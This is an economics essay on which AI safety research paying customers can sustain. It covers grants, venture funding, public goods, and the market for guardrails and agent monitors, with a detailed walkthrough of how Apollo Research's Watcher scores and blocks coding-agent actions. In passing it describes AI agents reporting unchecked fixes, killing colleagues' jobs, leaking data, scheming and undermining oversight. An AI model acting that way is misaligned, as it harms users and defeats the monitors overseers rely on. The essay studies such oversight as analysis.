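# Which AI Alignment and Safety Research Paying Customers Can Sustain

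## What safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and not cause serious harm. Alignment research is the part concerned with a system's goals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its abilities the way people intend, where "people" may mean the developer, the user, a particular community or society at large. Which people are meant affects funding, because customers will pay for a system that follows their own wishes but may pay nothing extra for one that also avoids harming others.

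Some safety research deals with failures that users already encounter, such as a chatbot that invents a court case or a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files. Catastrophic-risk research addresses large-scale harm from highly capable AI. The standard example is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

Some of this research happens at frontier developers, the companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general AI models. Startups, nonprofits, universities and government institutes also do it. All of them have to find money for salaries and computing time.

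### The main kinds of work

A guardrail is software around a model that screens its inputs, outputs or actions and blocks some of them. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes one such product, Watcher, which monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision) in real time and lets a user track what they are all doing.

Human feedback shapes a model after its first round of training on large amounts of text. People judge the model's answers, and further training pushes it towards the answers they prefer. A nurse, for instance, might read two replies to a question about a drug dose and mark the safer one. Training-data vendors recruit people to do this work and sell their judgments to developers, along with expert-written examples and practice tasks.

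An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, meant to inform a decision such as whether to release it. Evaluations often include red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside its premises, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

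Interpretability research uses a model's internal activity to work out what happens inside it. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, by the startup Goodfire, reports that the company used interpretability methods while training a language model and halved its hallucinations, which are false statements the model presents as fact.

Alignment theory uses definitions, proofs and arguments, often about systems that do not exist yet. One of its problems is corrigibility, or how to specify an agent that has no reason to resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, lists a small fund specifically for this problem.

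Governance research is the study of what rules and institutions should govern AI. It is not strictly technical, but many organisations that do technical safety research also do it. The governance team at Apollo Research, for example, studies loss of control, the use of powerful models inside the companies that built them, and the automation of AI research.

### Benefits that a seller can withhold

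Watcher is a service, and its seller can cut off a customer who stops paying. But once a researcher posts a proof about corrigibility online, every developer can use it, including those that contributed nothing. Economists call such a proof a public good because many people can use it at once without leaving less for others, and people who do not pay cannot easily be excluded.

Much research benefits both the customers who pay for it and people who don't. The benefit to people who didn't pay is called a spillover. Volvo developed the three-point seat belt for its own cars and then let other carmakers use the patent for free, so drivers of other makes benefited from research that Volvo's customers had funded.

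Carol, who wrote a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum for founders choosing between a nonprofit and a company, argues that a company can do many kinds of good but earns money only from benefits it can withhold from people who do not pay, and only when its users are able to pay. The six kinds of work above do not divide neatly into those that can earn money this way and those that cannot. For example, an interpretability method can be a tool behind a login or a free paper, and the same researchers may produce both. Whether the work can earn money depends on its subject and on a few economic properties of the work and its buyers.

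### Four sources of money

Customers pay for a product or service that they receive. BlueDot Impact, which trains people entering AI safety, published an essay in favour of safety startups. The essay suggests that frontier developers might buy interpretability tools and evaluation software. Startups that build on someone else's model might buy content screening and red-teaming, while large enterprises and governments might want guardrails and hallucination detection. The essay also proposes audits, certification and insurance that would reward safer models.

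A seller learns quickly when a customer loses interest, because the customer cancels or does not renew. Carol puts the delay at days or even seconds, compared with three to twelve months between fundraising rounds at a donor-funded nonprofit. A seller with hundreds of customers survives losing one, but the loss is much riskier for a seller whose only customers are a handful of frontier developers.

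Equity funding is money that investors give a company in exchange for a share of it. It has no repayment schedule, and investors get their money back only if the company becomes valuable enough for someone to buy it or for them to sell their shares. Venture capital is equity funding from funds that back many young companies and rely on a few very large successes, which affects the companies they look for. BlueDot Impact estimates that venture capital for the whole AI industry, not just safety companies, was about $190 billion in 2025.

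An investor who loses interest cannot normally take back money already invested, but can refuse to invest more. A company that spends more than it earns must then find another investor, cut its costs or close. BlueDot Impact argues that this is safer than depending on grants, because a company with a strong business case can turn to many other investors. The argument depends mostly on the business case staying strong. Investors see the same sales figures and news, so if the business case weakens, they may all refuse to invest in the same quarter.

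Shareholders also get a say in what the company does, and Carol warns that they may treat revenue as the goal, whereas the founders saw it as a rough measure of usefulness. Many AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have therefore become public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters require directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Carol thinks this structure gives directors some protection from investor pressure but sees few legal mechanisms that would make them put the purpose first.

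Grant funding is money that grantmakers and governments give for research without expecting ownership or a financial return. They receive progress towards a purpose, in the form of papers, reports and trained people. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and in 2026 was on track to commit more than $1 billion. Its largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Among governments, the UK's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund for alignment research, and two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, pay university teams to work on interpretability and control. A government can also be a customer, when it buys an evaluation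 for its own use.

When a grantmaker loses interest, the recipient usually has no sales income and must persuade another grantmaker to fund it. Manifund's bulletin records several such withdrawals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund once announced yearly grants for AI safety but seems never to have made them. An AI safety fund at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, appears to be winding down.

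The first of these cases shows that a funder may withdraw for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the research. The outgoing managers blamed the closure partly on institutional friction around grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. The damage was limited because a successor fund opened at once and most of the remaining money went to existing applicants through another funding round. Some recipients reduce the risk by relying on several funders from the start. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation.

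Frontier developers pay their in-house safety researchers from their own budgets. The developer gets work fitted to its own models, sees the results first and decides what to publish. If its leaders lose interest, they can move the researchers and computing time to another project within weeks, since no contract or grant agreement with an outsider prevents it. Outsiders may not hear about the change.

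Developers also fund outside safety work, in more than one role. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, Anthropic and OpenAI both back the British alignment fund, and Apollo Research runs evaluation campaigns with frontier developers. If two or three companies became less willing to fund this work, an independent safety organisation could lose a customer and an investor and receive a smaller grant at about the same time.

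An organisation's legal form does not determine where its money comes from. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, but it can charge for services. Manifund, a nonprofit grant platform, covers most of its costs with a 5% fee on the donations that pass through it. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in AI companies. By default it donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy grants might affect.

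### Revenue and investment

Revenue is money customers pay for what a company delivers, while investment is money investors pay for a share of the company. A company can pay salaries from either, so the two are easy to confuse, but they are evidence of different things.

Goodfire, for example, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A valuation is the price per share in the latest sale multiplied by the company's total number of shares. If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, as is usual, the investors bought 12% of Goodfire (150/1,250). They paid that price because they expect somebody to pay more later. The announcement lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute (a biology research organisation) as partners but gives no revenue figure.

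Nine months later, the price was much higher. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. This is evidence that one frontier developer values interpretability highly, but a price for owning the company doesn't show whether hospitals, banks or other developers would pay enough each year to sustain a large team of interpretability researchers.

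Carol raises Google as a counterexample to the idea that a company must have revenue early. Google began without a business model and did very well, though it already had a product that people wanted to use. Carol concedes that until revenue arrives, founders depend on the trust of venture capitalists, much as a nonprofit depends on the trust of grantmakers. A safety startup living on investment, like a nonprofit living on grants, therefore relies on the judgment of a few people, who can be wrong for years before anything corrects them.

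Customers sustain a piece of research only when their payments cover its cost after all the company's other expenses. Suppose a guardrail company has sales of $10 million a year and spends $6 million on serving its customers and $9 million on research. Its customers cover the service and $4 million of the research, and investors cover the other $5 million. If the investors stopped, the company would lose the funding for more than half of its research, even if no customer left.

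Revenue also doesn't show how much safer a product makes anyone. BlueDot Impact calls revenue "a reality check", and it does test whether somebody wants the product at its price. But Carol points out that companies can also make money while harming the world, a limit that BlueDot Impact partly accepts.

Apollo Research has already moved through several of these arrangements. It began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*), and worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds money and handles administration for a project without a charity of its own. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, citing fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It also set up a separate product team and added governance rules meant to hold the company to its mission.

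Customers may well pay for Watcher, but it is less clear that they will pay for Apollo's governance work or for research into dangers no customer has yet encountered. Across the field, it is similarly unclear which safety research can be funded by sales and which will always need money from a grantmaker, a government or a developer. If equity replaced grants as the main source of money, how would that change who founds the field's organisations, which problems they choose and which results they publish?

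## What makes safety work saleable

A retailer with an AI chatbot on its website can buy a filter that blocks bad answers before shoppers see them. No retailer buys theorems about corrigibility, even though such a theorem might one day prevent far more harm than the filter. Four conditions account for most of the difference, and a sale is likely when all four hold reasonably well:

1. The buyer itself bears the harm that the work prevents.
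2. The seller can withhold the benefit from people who do not pay.
3. The buyer can tell good work from bad.
4. The benefit comes soon enough to matter to the buyer.

Suppose a researcher publishes a proof that AI agents built to a certain design never gain by preventing their own shutdown. This result does badly on most of the four conditions, whereas the filter does fairly well on all of them.

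### Who bears the harm

When a chatbot promises a refund that the retailer never offered, the retailer either pays it or loses a customer. A filter that catches the promise saves the retailer money. If the same chatbot helps a visitor write a scam message, a stranger bears the loss, and the retailer gains little by preventing it unless someone traces the message back. Blocking scam messages may take nearly the same engineering as blocking false promises, but a vendor can't charge the retailer nearly as much for it.

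The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) treats underinvestment in safety as a market failure. It argues that companies have less reason to invest when harms are spread across many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to a source. Its example is an AI system used to make sexual images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that adds nothing to the developer's cost of building the product.

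Lawsuits could move some of these costs back to the companies. But Bengio and colleagues find it unclear how well existing liability law will work for AI, because responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it and the user. Outsiders also rarely know fully how a developer managed its risks, which makes it harder to trace an injury to a particular design choice.

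The theorem concerns loss of control, which could harm almost everyone. Even the frontier developer responsible would bear only a small part of the damage. Its shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a disaster ten times larger gives them no additional financial reason to prevent it. Executives may have strong personal reasons to prevent a disaster, but those reasons do not create a market for safety work.

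### Keeping non-payers out

The filter, like Watcher, is a service that its vendor can withhold. Rivals may copy the general idea or hire the vendor's engineers, so the vendor loses some of the benefit but can keep enough to run a business. The published theorem is a public good, and its author cannot patent it because patent law does not cover mathematical theorems.

Economists have long used this problem to explain why firms spend too little on basic research, which aims to understand something without a particular product in mind. Richard Nelson pointed out in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that a firm cannot predict where the results will be useful, and that they are often useful outside its own line of business. A company with many kinds of products is more likely to be able to use what its researchers find. By this reasoning, a frontier developer, which trains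 models and sells products built on them, has more use for a surprising alignment result than a company that sells only filters.

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect too little private research. Research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken researchers' motive to succeed. The inventor can capture only part of the value. Information costs almost nothing to reuse, so any price that rewards the inventor also stops some people from using it.

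To show how hard it is to capture the value, Arrow imagines tests which reveal that a certain metal resists high heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property. Researchers who then test related metals would owe the discoverer something too, and so would the people who benefit from their discoveries. No workable patent system could track all these debts.

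Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results serve only as inputs to other research. The theorem fits this description, since its first users would be other theorists, and engineers might build something from their work years later. The author could try to profit by keeping the proof secret, but then nobody else could extend it or find its mistakes. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) suggests why secrecy is so harmful. If invention consists of combining ideas, each new idea greatly increases the number of possible combinations, but when the idea is secret, only its owner can try them.

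Arrow concluded that the best allocation of resources would require the government, or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss, to finance research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing research, considers several serious theoretical objections to public subsidies. It still finds that the evidence favours the general presumption that markets alone would invest too little in scientific and technical knowledge.

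### Telling good work from bad

A retailer can try a filter for a month and count the false refund promises that get through. This works for failures that happen every week, but not for an attack that comes about once in ten years, because a year without one is about 90% likely even with no filter. The retailer could be satisfied with a useless product and renew it for several years.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Akerlof's example was used cars, but invented prices for filters illustrate the same problem. Suppose half the filters on sale are good ones, worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costing $70,000 to supply. The rest are worth $20,000 and cost $10,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Vendors of good filters cannot cover their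 costs at that price, so they leave. Buyers then realise that only poor filters remain and offer no more than $20,000. They would have paid enough to keep the good filters on sale if they could have recognised them.

Protection against rare AI failures is a credence good, the term Michael Darby and Edi Karni used in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so cannot tell whether the operation was necessary. Similarly, a buyer who sees no AI failure cannot tell whether the protection was necessary. A guarantee or a vendor's reputation may reassure the buyer. An independent audit can help too, though the company under audit often pays for it.

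Published test scores are only a partial remedy. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a customer who chose by those scores would have had no warning of the errors.

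The theorem does better here than many products because specialists can check a proof line by line, though it is harder for them to check whether its assumptions describe any AI system that a buyer will ever own. As Arrow noticed, buyers of any information also do not know what it is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

### How long the buyer has to wait

Companies value a benefit less the later it comes. A company that wants a 12% yearly return will pay at most about $893,000 today for a $1 million benefit that arrives in one year. It will pay at most about $183,000 if the benefit is fifteen years away, and about $18,000 if the benefit also has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving.

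The filter works from the day the retailer installs it. The theorem may help only with a kind of AI system that nobody has built yet, and developers may build a different kind instead.

Delaying a release by even a few weeks can be expensive for a frontier developer. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor. Safety work that fits into the release schedule is therefore much easier to sell to developers than work that would lengthen it.

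### How much protection a customer will buy

Even when all four conditions hold, there is a limit to how much protection is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a company should spend to protect its information from attackers, and they suggest that the model could also apply to other assets. In a simple version, the company starts with a chance v of suffering a loss L, and spends z dollars to reduce that chance. (Gordon and Loeb also allow for the possibility that nobody attacks. Here an attack is certain.) A number α describes how quickly spending reduces the chance. The company chooses z to make the sum of its remaining expected loss and its spending as small as possible:

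vL/(αz + 1) + z

Suppose α is 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 then cuts the chance of a loss in half, and another $100,000 brings it down to a third of where it started. Each dollar helps less than the one before. One more dollar reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)², and the company should stop when that reduction is worth exactly one dollar. Solving for z gives:

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

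Suppose the chance of harm is 20% at the start, and an accident would cost the company $10 million but society as a whole, including the company, $1 billion.

| Whose loss counts | Loss (L) | Expected loss with no spending | Best spending | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's only | $10 million | $2 million | about $347,000 | 4.5% |
| Everyone's | $1 billion | $200 million | about $4.4 million | 0.45% |

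The difference, about $4 million, is protection that would be worth buying for society but that no customer will fund. Spending it would reduce society's expected loss by about $40 million but the company's own by only about $400,000, or ten cents for each extra dollar. A better sales pitch cannot close this gap, because the company is right that the extra protection would cost it more than it saves.

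In this calculation, research raises α, so each dollar of protection achieves more. If a new method doubled α, the company's lowest total cost (spending plus remaining expected loss) would fall from about $794,000 to $582,000, so it would pay up to $212,000 for access. A vendor with a hundred such customers could collect as much as $21 million if it could keep non-payers out, while a researcher who published the method would collect nothing from them.

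Under the same formula and with the same α, a company whose expected loss is below $100,000 should spend nothing on additional protection. Gordon and Loeb also examine cases in which a very vulnerable asset is extremely expensive to protect. For one such asset, with a potential loss of $400,000, the best spending is zero when the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. Customers pay to reduce danger, so they may spend nothing on a grave problem that nobody yet knows how to reduce.

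For both families of cases, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level of spending stays below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the formula above, the limit is 25%. A customer that expects to lose $2 million would therefore never find it worthwhile to spend more than about $740,000 on all its additional protection, so several vendors may be competing for a rather small budget.

The 37% limit depends on several conditions. Each additional dollar must reduce the chance of harm, but by less than the one before, and the reduction must follow one of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb chose. The company must already have basic security in place, so that it faces no large fixed cost before the first improvement. It must also care only about the average outcome, and not pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin. Gordon and Loeb therefore exclude catastrophic losses and the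 protection of national or public assets.

They left open whether the limit holds for other curves. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that it does not. If a large enough budget can almost remove the threat, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss, and if the curve is allowed to be slightly less smooth, it can approach 100%. The 37% figure therefore holds only for particular curves and is not a general rule for AI safety. It is much safer to rely on the weaker limit that a company that cares only about average outcomes will never gain by spending more than its own expected loss.

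### When several companies use the same model

Gordon and Loeb study one company on its own. Many companies that use AI rent the same model from one provider, and each can benefit from safety work that the provider does for all of them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines who pays for safety in that situation. The example is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, and the provider bears none directly. The model has four steps:

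1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its AI model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much additional safety training to do for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone in the model tries to maximise profit and anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the last step first and works backwards. Accident costs fall as safety training increases, following a curve of the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the accidents in the model are smaller errors that become less common at a predictable rate as the developers add training data.

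Each agency has a target level of safety, which depends on its costs and sales. The provider's training counts towards the target, and the agency makes up the rest. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but the total never falls.

The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the combined profit of the industry, including the provider. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take bookings from its rivals, so much of its gain comes at their expense. With five agencies whose services are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), under the formulas, a cost saving is worth 2.3 times as much to the agency that achieves it as to the industry.

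But industry profit is a low standard. The same five agencies spend slightly too little once the calculation includes travellers' gains from cheaper services. Tsoy's basic measure of those gains leaves out the direct harm accidents do to travellers.

The provider's training makes the model safer for every agency at once, so the total benefit grows with the number of agencies. But the provider spends the money before bargaining begins, and it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose it charges subscriptions and splits the gains from each deal evenly with the agency. If its training data is only moderately useful for the agencies' own tasks (again 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider's safety level is only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they can't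 do so together because each negotiates separately.

When the provider does all the safety training, it can spend more on it than is best for industry profit, because competition makes a safer model more valuable to each agency and so raises the fees the provider can charge.

This is compatible with the warning from Bengio and colleagues that competition makes developers less careful, because the two kinds of competition are different. Tsoy's agencies pay for their own accidents, so a safer chatbot lowers their costs and helps them compete. Frontier developers racing to release a model gain customers by being early, and other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Even in Tsoy's model, competition does not always increase safety, because as more agencies enter the market, each sells less and has less reason to invest in its own chatbot.

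Tsoy finds that if a law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety spending stays the same. Liability for harm that neither side had been paying for can increase safety spending, as long as safety training can prevent most of that harm. If it cannot, the new costs mainly make the AI model less profitable and weaken everyone's reason to invest in it. Compulsory insurance and security regulation can also turn harm to outsiders into a cost that some customer will pay to avoid.

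## Guardrails and monitoring for companies that use AI

A company that lets AI agents work in its databases bears much of the cost when one deletes a table or leaks a password. It therefore has its own reasons to pay for protection, and many vendors offer it. The *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory that the vendor Prompt Security keeps up to date, listed 457 vendors in October 2026. The Agent Security Index, which covers only tools for securing agents, listed 102 tools in November, 42 of them open source.

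### What the products do

The simplest product is a text filter like the one on the retailer's chatbot. Fiddler AI sells one called Centor, which stops malicious prompts and harmful answers. Deutscher (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* that, according to Fiddler, the filter adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. Few chatbot users would notice that delay.

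An agent can do damage without writing anything offensive, so other products check its actions, such as running a command or editing a database. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Zenity's software, which finds the agents in a company's network and lists the tools and data that each can reach. It might flag an agent that has permission to change a database it only needs to read. Administrators write in ordinary language what agents must not do, and the software turns this into rules and checks every action against them. It blocks the action or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is.

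After a breach, security teams also need to find out what went wrong. Zenity logs the reasoning steps that led to the breach and identifies the user session that launched the agent. Other products send their findings to a SIEM, the system where a security team collects alerts from all its software.

Companies can also buy automated tests to run before they launch an agent. Fiddler's software compares combinations of models and settings to find the least risky one. Dreadnode runs simulated cyberattacks and ranks the weaknesses by severity, so administrators can fix the worst first. Promptfoo's reports include a suggested fix for each weakness. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, notes that Promptfoo can also turn the findings into rules for blocking attacks after launch.

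### One action on its way through Watcher

Apollo Research is best known for studying scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while appearing aligned. Its *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced the company's product, Watcher, in February as a way to notice problems, and listed blocking harmful actions as a future feature. The version in its *Announcing Watcher Live* can stop an action before it happens.

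Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a test is slow. The agent reads some log files and then decides to restart the shared test servers, which would kill the jobs that colleagues are running. Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for customers, explains what happens to such a request:

1. Watcher intercepts the restart command on the engineer's machine before it runs.
2. It compares the command with about 60 built-in rules and any that the company has added. Watcher approved the reading of log files at this point, but no rule covers the restart.
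3. A small, cheap AI model gives the command a first score for severity. This model errs on the side of caution and passes on anything it scores at 6 or more out of 10.
4. A larger model scores the command again. It has more of the session to go on, including the engineer's recent decisions. Apollo's scale gives a 7 to a restart that kills colleagues' jobs.
5. By default, a score of 6 or more sends the command to the engineer, with an explanation. The engineer can approve it, reject it or ask for a change. The company can also set a score at which Watcher blocks the command by itself and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else.
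6. Watcher stores the session with its scores. The security team can open it in a web dashboard, and a serious finding also triggers a Slack message that names the user and the agent.

Out of 100,000 actions in Apollo's own traffic, the rules would settle about 55,000, and the small model would pass only about 6,000 to the larger one. Watcher would block or escalate fewer than 100. Because the larger, more expensive model examines so few actions, monitoring adds only 3–5% to the cost of running the agents and 6–8% to the time they take.

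The model's score depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to undo. Apollo recommends never blocking actions with scores of 1 to 3 and always blocking those with a 9 or 10. Customers set their own limit in between, so a bank can be stricter than someone building a personal website. A 10 means a catastrophe for the customer's organisation. Harm to outside clients can raise a score, but the scale has no level for harm to society.

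Some failures appear only over many actions, so a second set of monitors periodically reviews the whole session. These monitors may detect, for example, that an agent reported a fix without checking it. Apollo Research says Watcher is one of the few security products that target misalignment, including deception and attempts to undermine oversight, as well as ordinary security problems.

Apollo Research reports that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) a month for multinational enterprises and fast-growing companies that build agents. But Apollo offers a basic version for free, so this volume doesn't indicate how much revenue Watcher earns.

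### Why customers pay for fewer false alarms

Suppose one agent action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alert in a hundred is real.

If each alert takes two minutes to review, reviewing the alerts from the million actions takes about 340 hours. An engineer whose agent takes 500 actions in a session gets about five alerts per session, and sees one that flags a real problem about once in twenty sessions. Many engineers would switch the monitor off or approve everything without reading the alerts. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* cites a 2025 figure from the security company Snyk that 80% of developers bypass their employer's security policies for AI-written code.

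The vendor could improve this monitor in several ways:

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 0 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 1 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 90 | 10 | about 100 | 47% |

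Perfect detection stops one more harmful action but doesn't reduce the engineers' workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% saves them about 300 hours, so customers will pay much more for that than for perfect detection.

They may even prefer the monitor in the last row, which misses ten harmful actions. It requires about 900 fewer reviews than the monitor in the row above, saving about $1,800 at $2 each, but misses nine more harmful actions. It is therefore the better purchase only if a harmful action costs the company less than about $200 on average. This comparison assumes that people read every alert with care. If they stop paying attention because ten out of eleven alerts are false, the monitor with 99% detection will prevent much less harm than the table suggests.

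Apollo's test results fit this pattern. Apollo ran Watcher on 1,965 actions of varying severity, which it made by inserting failures into records of real coding sessions. Watcher flagged 93% of the actions with severity scores of 8 to 10, including every 9 and 10, and blocked none of the harmless ones. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if all 1,965 actions had been harmless, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would have had a better than one-in-three chance of blocking none of them. That rate would produce about 500 false alarms in a million actions.

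The figure from everyday use is more informative. If Watcher stops fewer than one action in 1,000, it raises fewer than 1,000 alerts per million actions, including false alarms. If 100 of those million actions are harmful and Watcher detects 93% of them, there would be at most about ten false alarms for each real one, which is much better than a hundred. However, Apollo measured the detection rate on failures it had designed itself.

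Protection against rare failures is much harder to sell. If a failure happens once in 100 million actions, a separate monitor for it with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about a million false alarms for each real case. At $2 per review, catching one case would cost about $2 million. A company might pay that to prevent a $50 million loss, but it would not pay that to prevent a $1 million loss, even if the same failure cost outsiders $100 million.

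Such a monitor is also a credence good, meaning that buyers can't readily judge its quality even after using it. A company whose agents take a million actions a month would wait about eight years, on average, for its first case. Vendors can use common failures to improve their monitors every week. Apollo Research turns flagged sessions into test cases and checks whether a proposed change would have caught the problem earlier. For failures that no customer has had, it has to rely on invented examples.

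Some severe failures get covered anyway because they resemble common ones. A monitor that stops an agent from publishing one password will probably also stop it from publishing ten thousand. The market is weakest where a dangerous action looks like ordinary work, since catching it would mean flagging a lot of ordinary work too. (Whether these monitors would also work on far more capable systems is a separate question.)

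### Who buys, and from which budget

The buyer is usually a company's security department. Engineers use Watcher every day, but the security team sets rules that the engineers cannot change. A vendor therefore has to satisfy the security team without annoying the engineers.

Data leaks are the most obvious reason to buy. Techzine reports that most of the problems in data from AgentMon, a monitoring product, came from unexpected AI behaviour in ordinary work, and relatively few from malware or outside attacks. The problems included exposed passwords, financial records and healthcare data. These figures come from a company that sells monitoring, but they describe the kind of frequent, costly failure that customers can recognise.

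Compliance is another reason, since a hospital or bank may have to show an auditor what its agents did and who approved it. The stored record is therefore valuable even in a month without incidents. When the software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026, it wanted compliance and governance features as well as security, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

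Reliability may matter more to engineers than either of these. Apollo argues that coding agents waste much of their users' time by ignoring instructions or editing the wrong files. It also argues that the same monitor can catch these mistakes, which gives engineers a reason to leave it on.

Security buyers cannot easily judge whether Watcher is worth the money. They can measure the expense of running it exactly, but they mostly have to guess at the losses it prevents because, as Apollo itself admits, the cost of a particular bad action is hard to estimate. A company that spends $1 million a year on coding agents would pay another $30,000 to $50,000 just to run the monitoring models.

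Sacra's *Bundling Threatens Independent AI Security* argues that startups often find it harder to get through legal review, be approved as a new supplier and secure a new line in the budget than to prove that their product works. A bank that already uses Cisco's security software can add AI protection when it renews its contract, but buying a startup's monitor would require a separate purchase. The startup may therefore lose to the bundle even if its monitor is slightly better.

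Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, has disclosed sales figures for its AI security platform, Prisma AIRS. Alspach (2026), in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*, reports that the platform had more than 1,000 customers in November 2026, five quarters after launch, and nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions. That is less than $170,000 per customer on average. Prisma AIRS is the fastest-growing product in the company's history, but it accounts for under 2% of recurring revenue from all the company's newer security products, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026) puts at $9.73 billion.

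### How long independent vendors last

Security companies have bought many of the best-known startups. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counted eight buyers that spent more than $2 billion over 18 months in 2024 and 2025. The buyers wanted researchers and a quick route to market, but above all they wanted to avoid being the only large security company without an AI security product. Tight customer budgets and rules that differed by country made joining a larger company attractive to the startups.

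| Startup | Buyer and year | Price | Where the product went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco, 2024 | about $500 million (estimate) | Cisco Security Cloud |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | $650 million | Prisma AIRS |
| Lakera | Check Point, 2025 | about $300 million | Check Point AI Guardrails |
| CalypsoAI | F5, 2025 | $180 million | F5's software for running and securing applications |
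| Promptfoo | OpenAI, 2026 | undisclosed | OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing agents (planned) |

The prices come from Forrester, although Security Careers Help gives a lower figure of about $400 million for Robust Intelligence. CalypsoAI had raised more than $40 million in venture capital since 2018, according to F5, so it sold for roughly four times what investors had put in.

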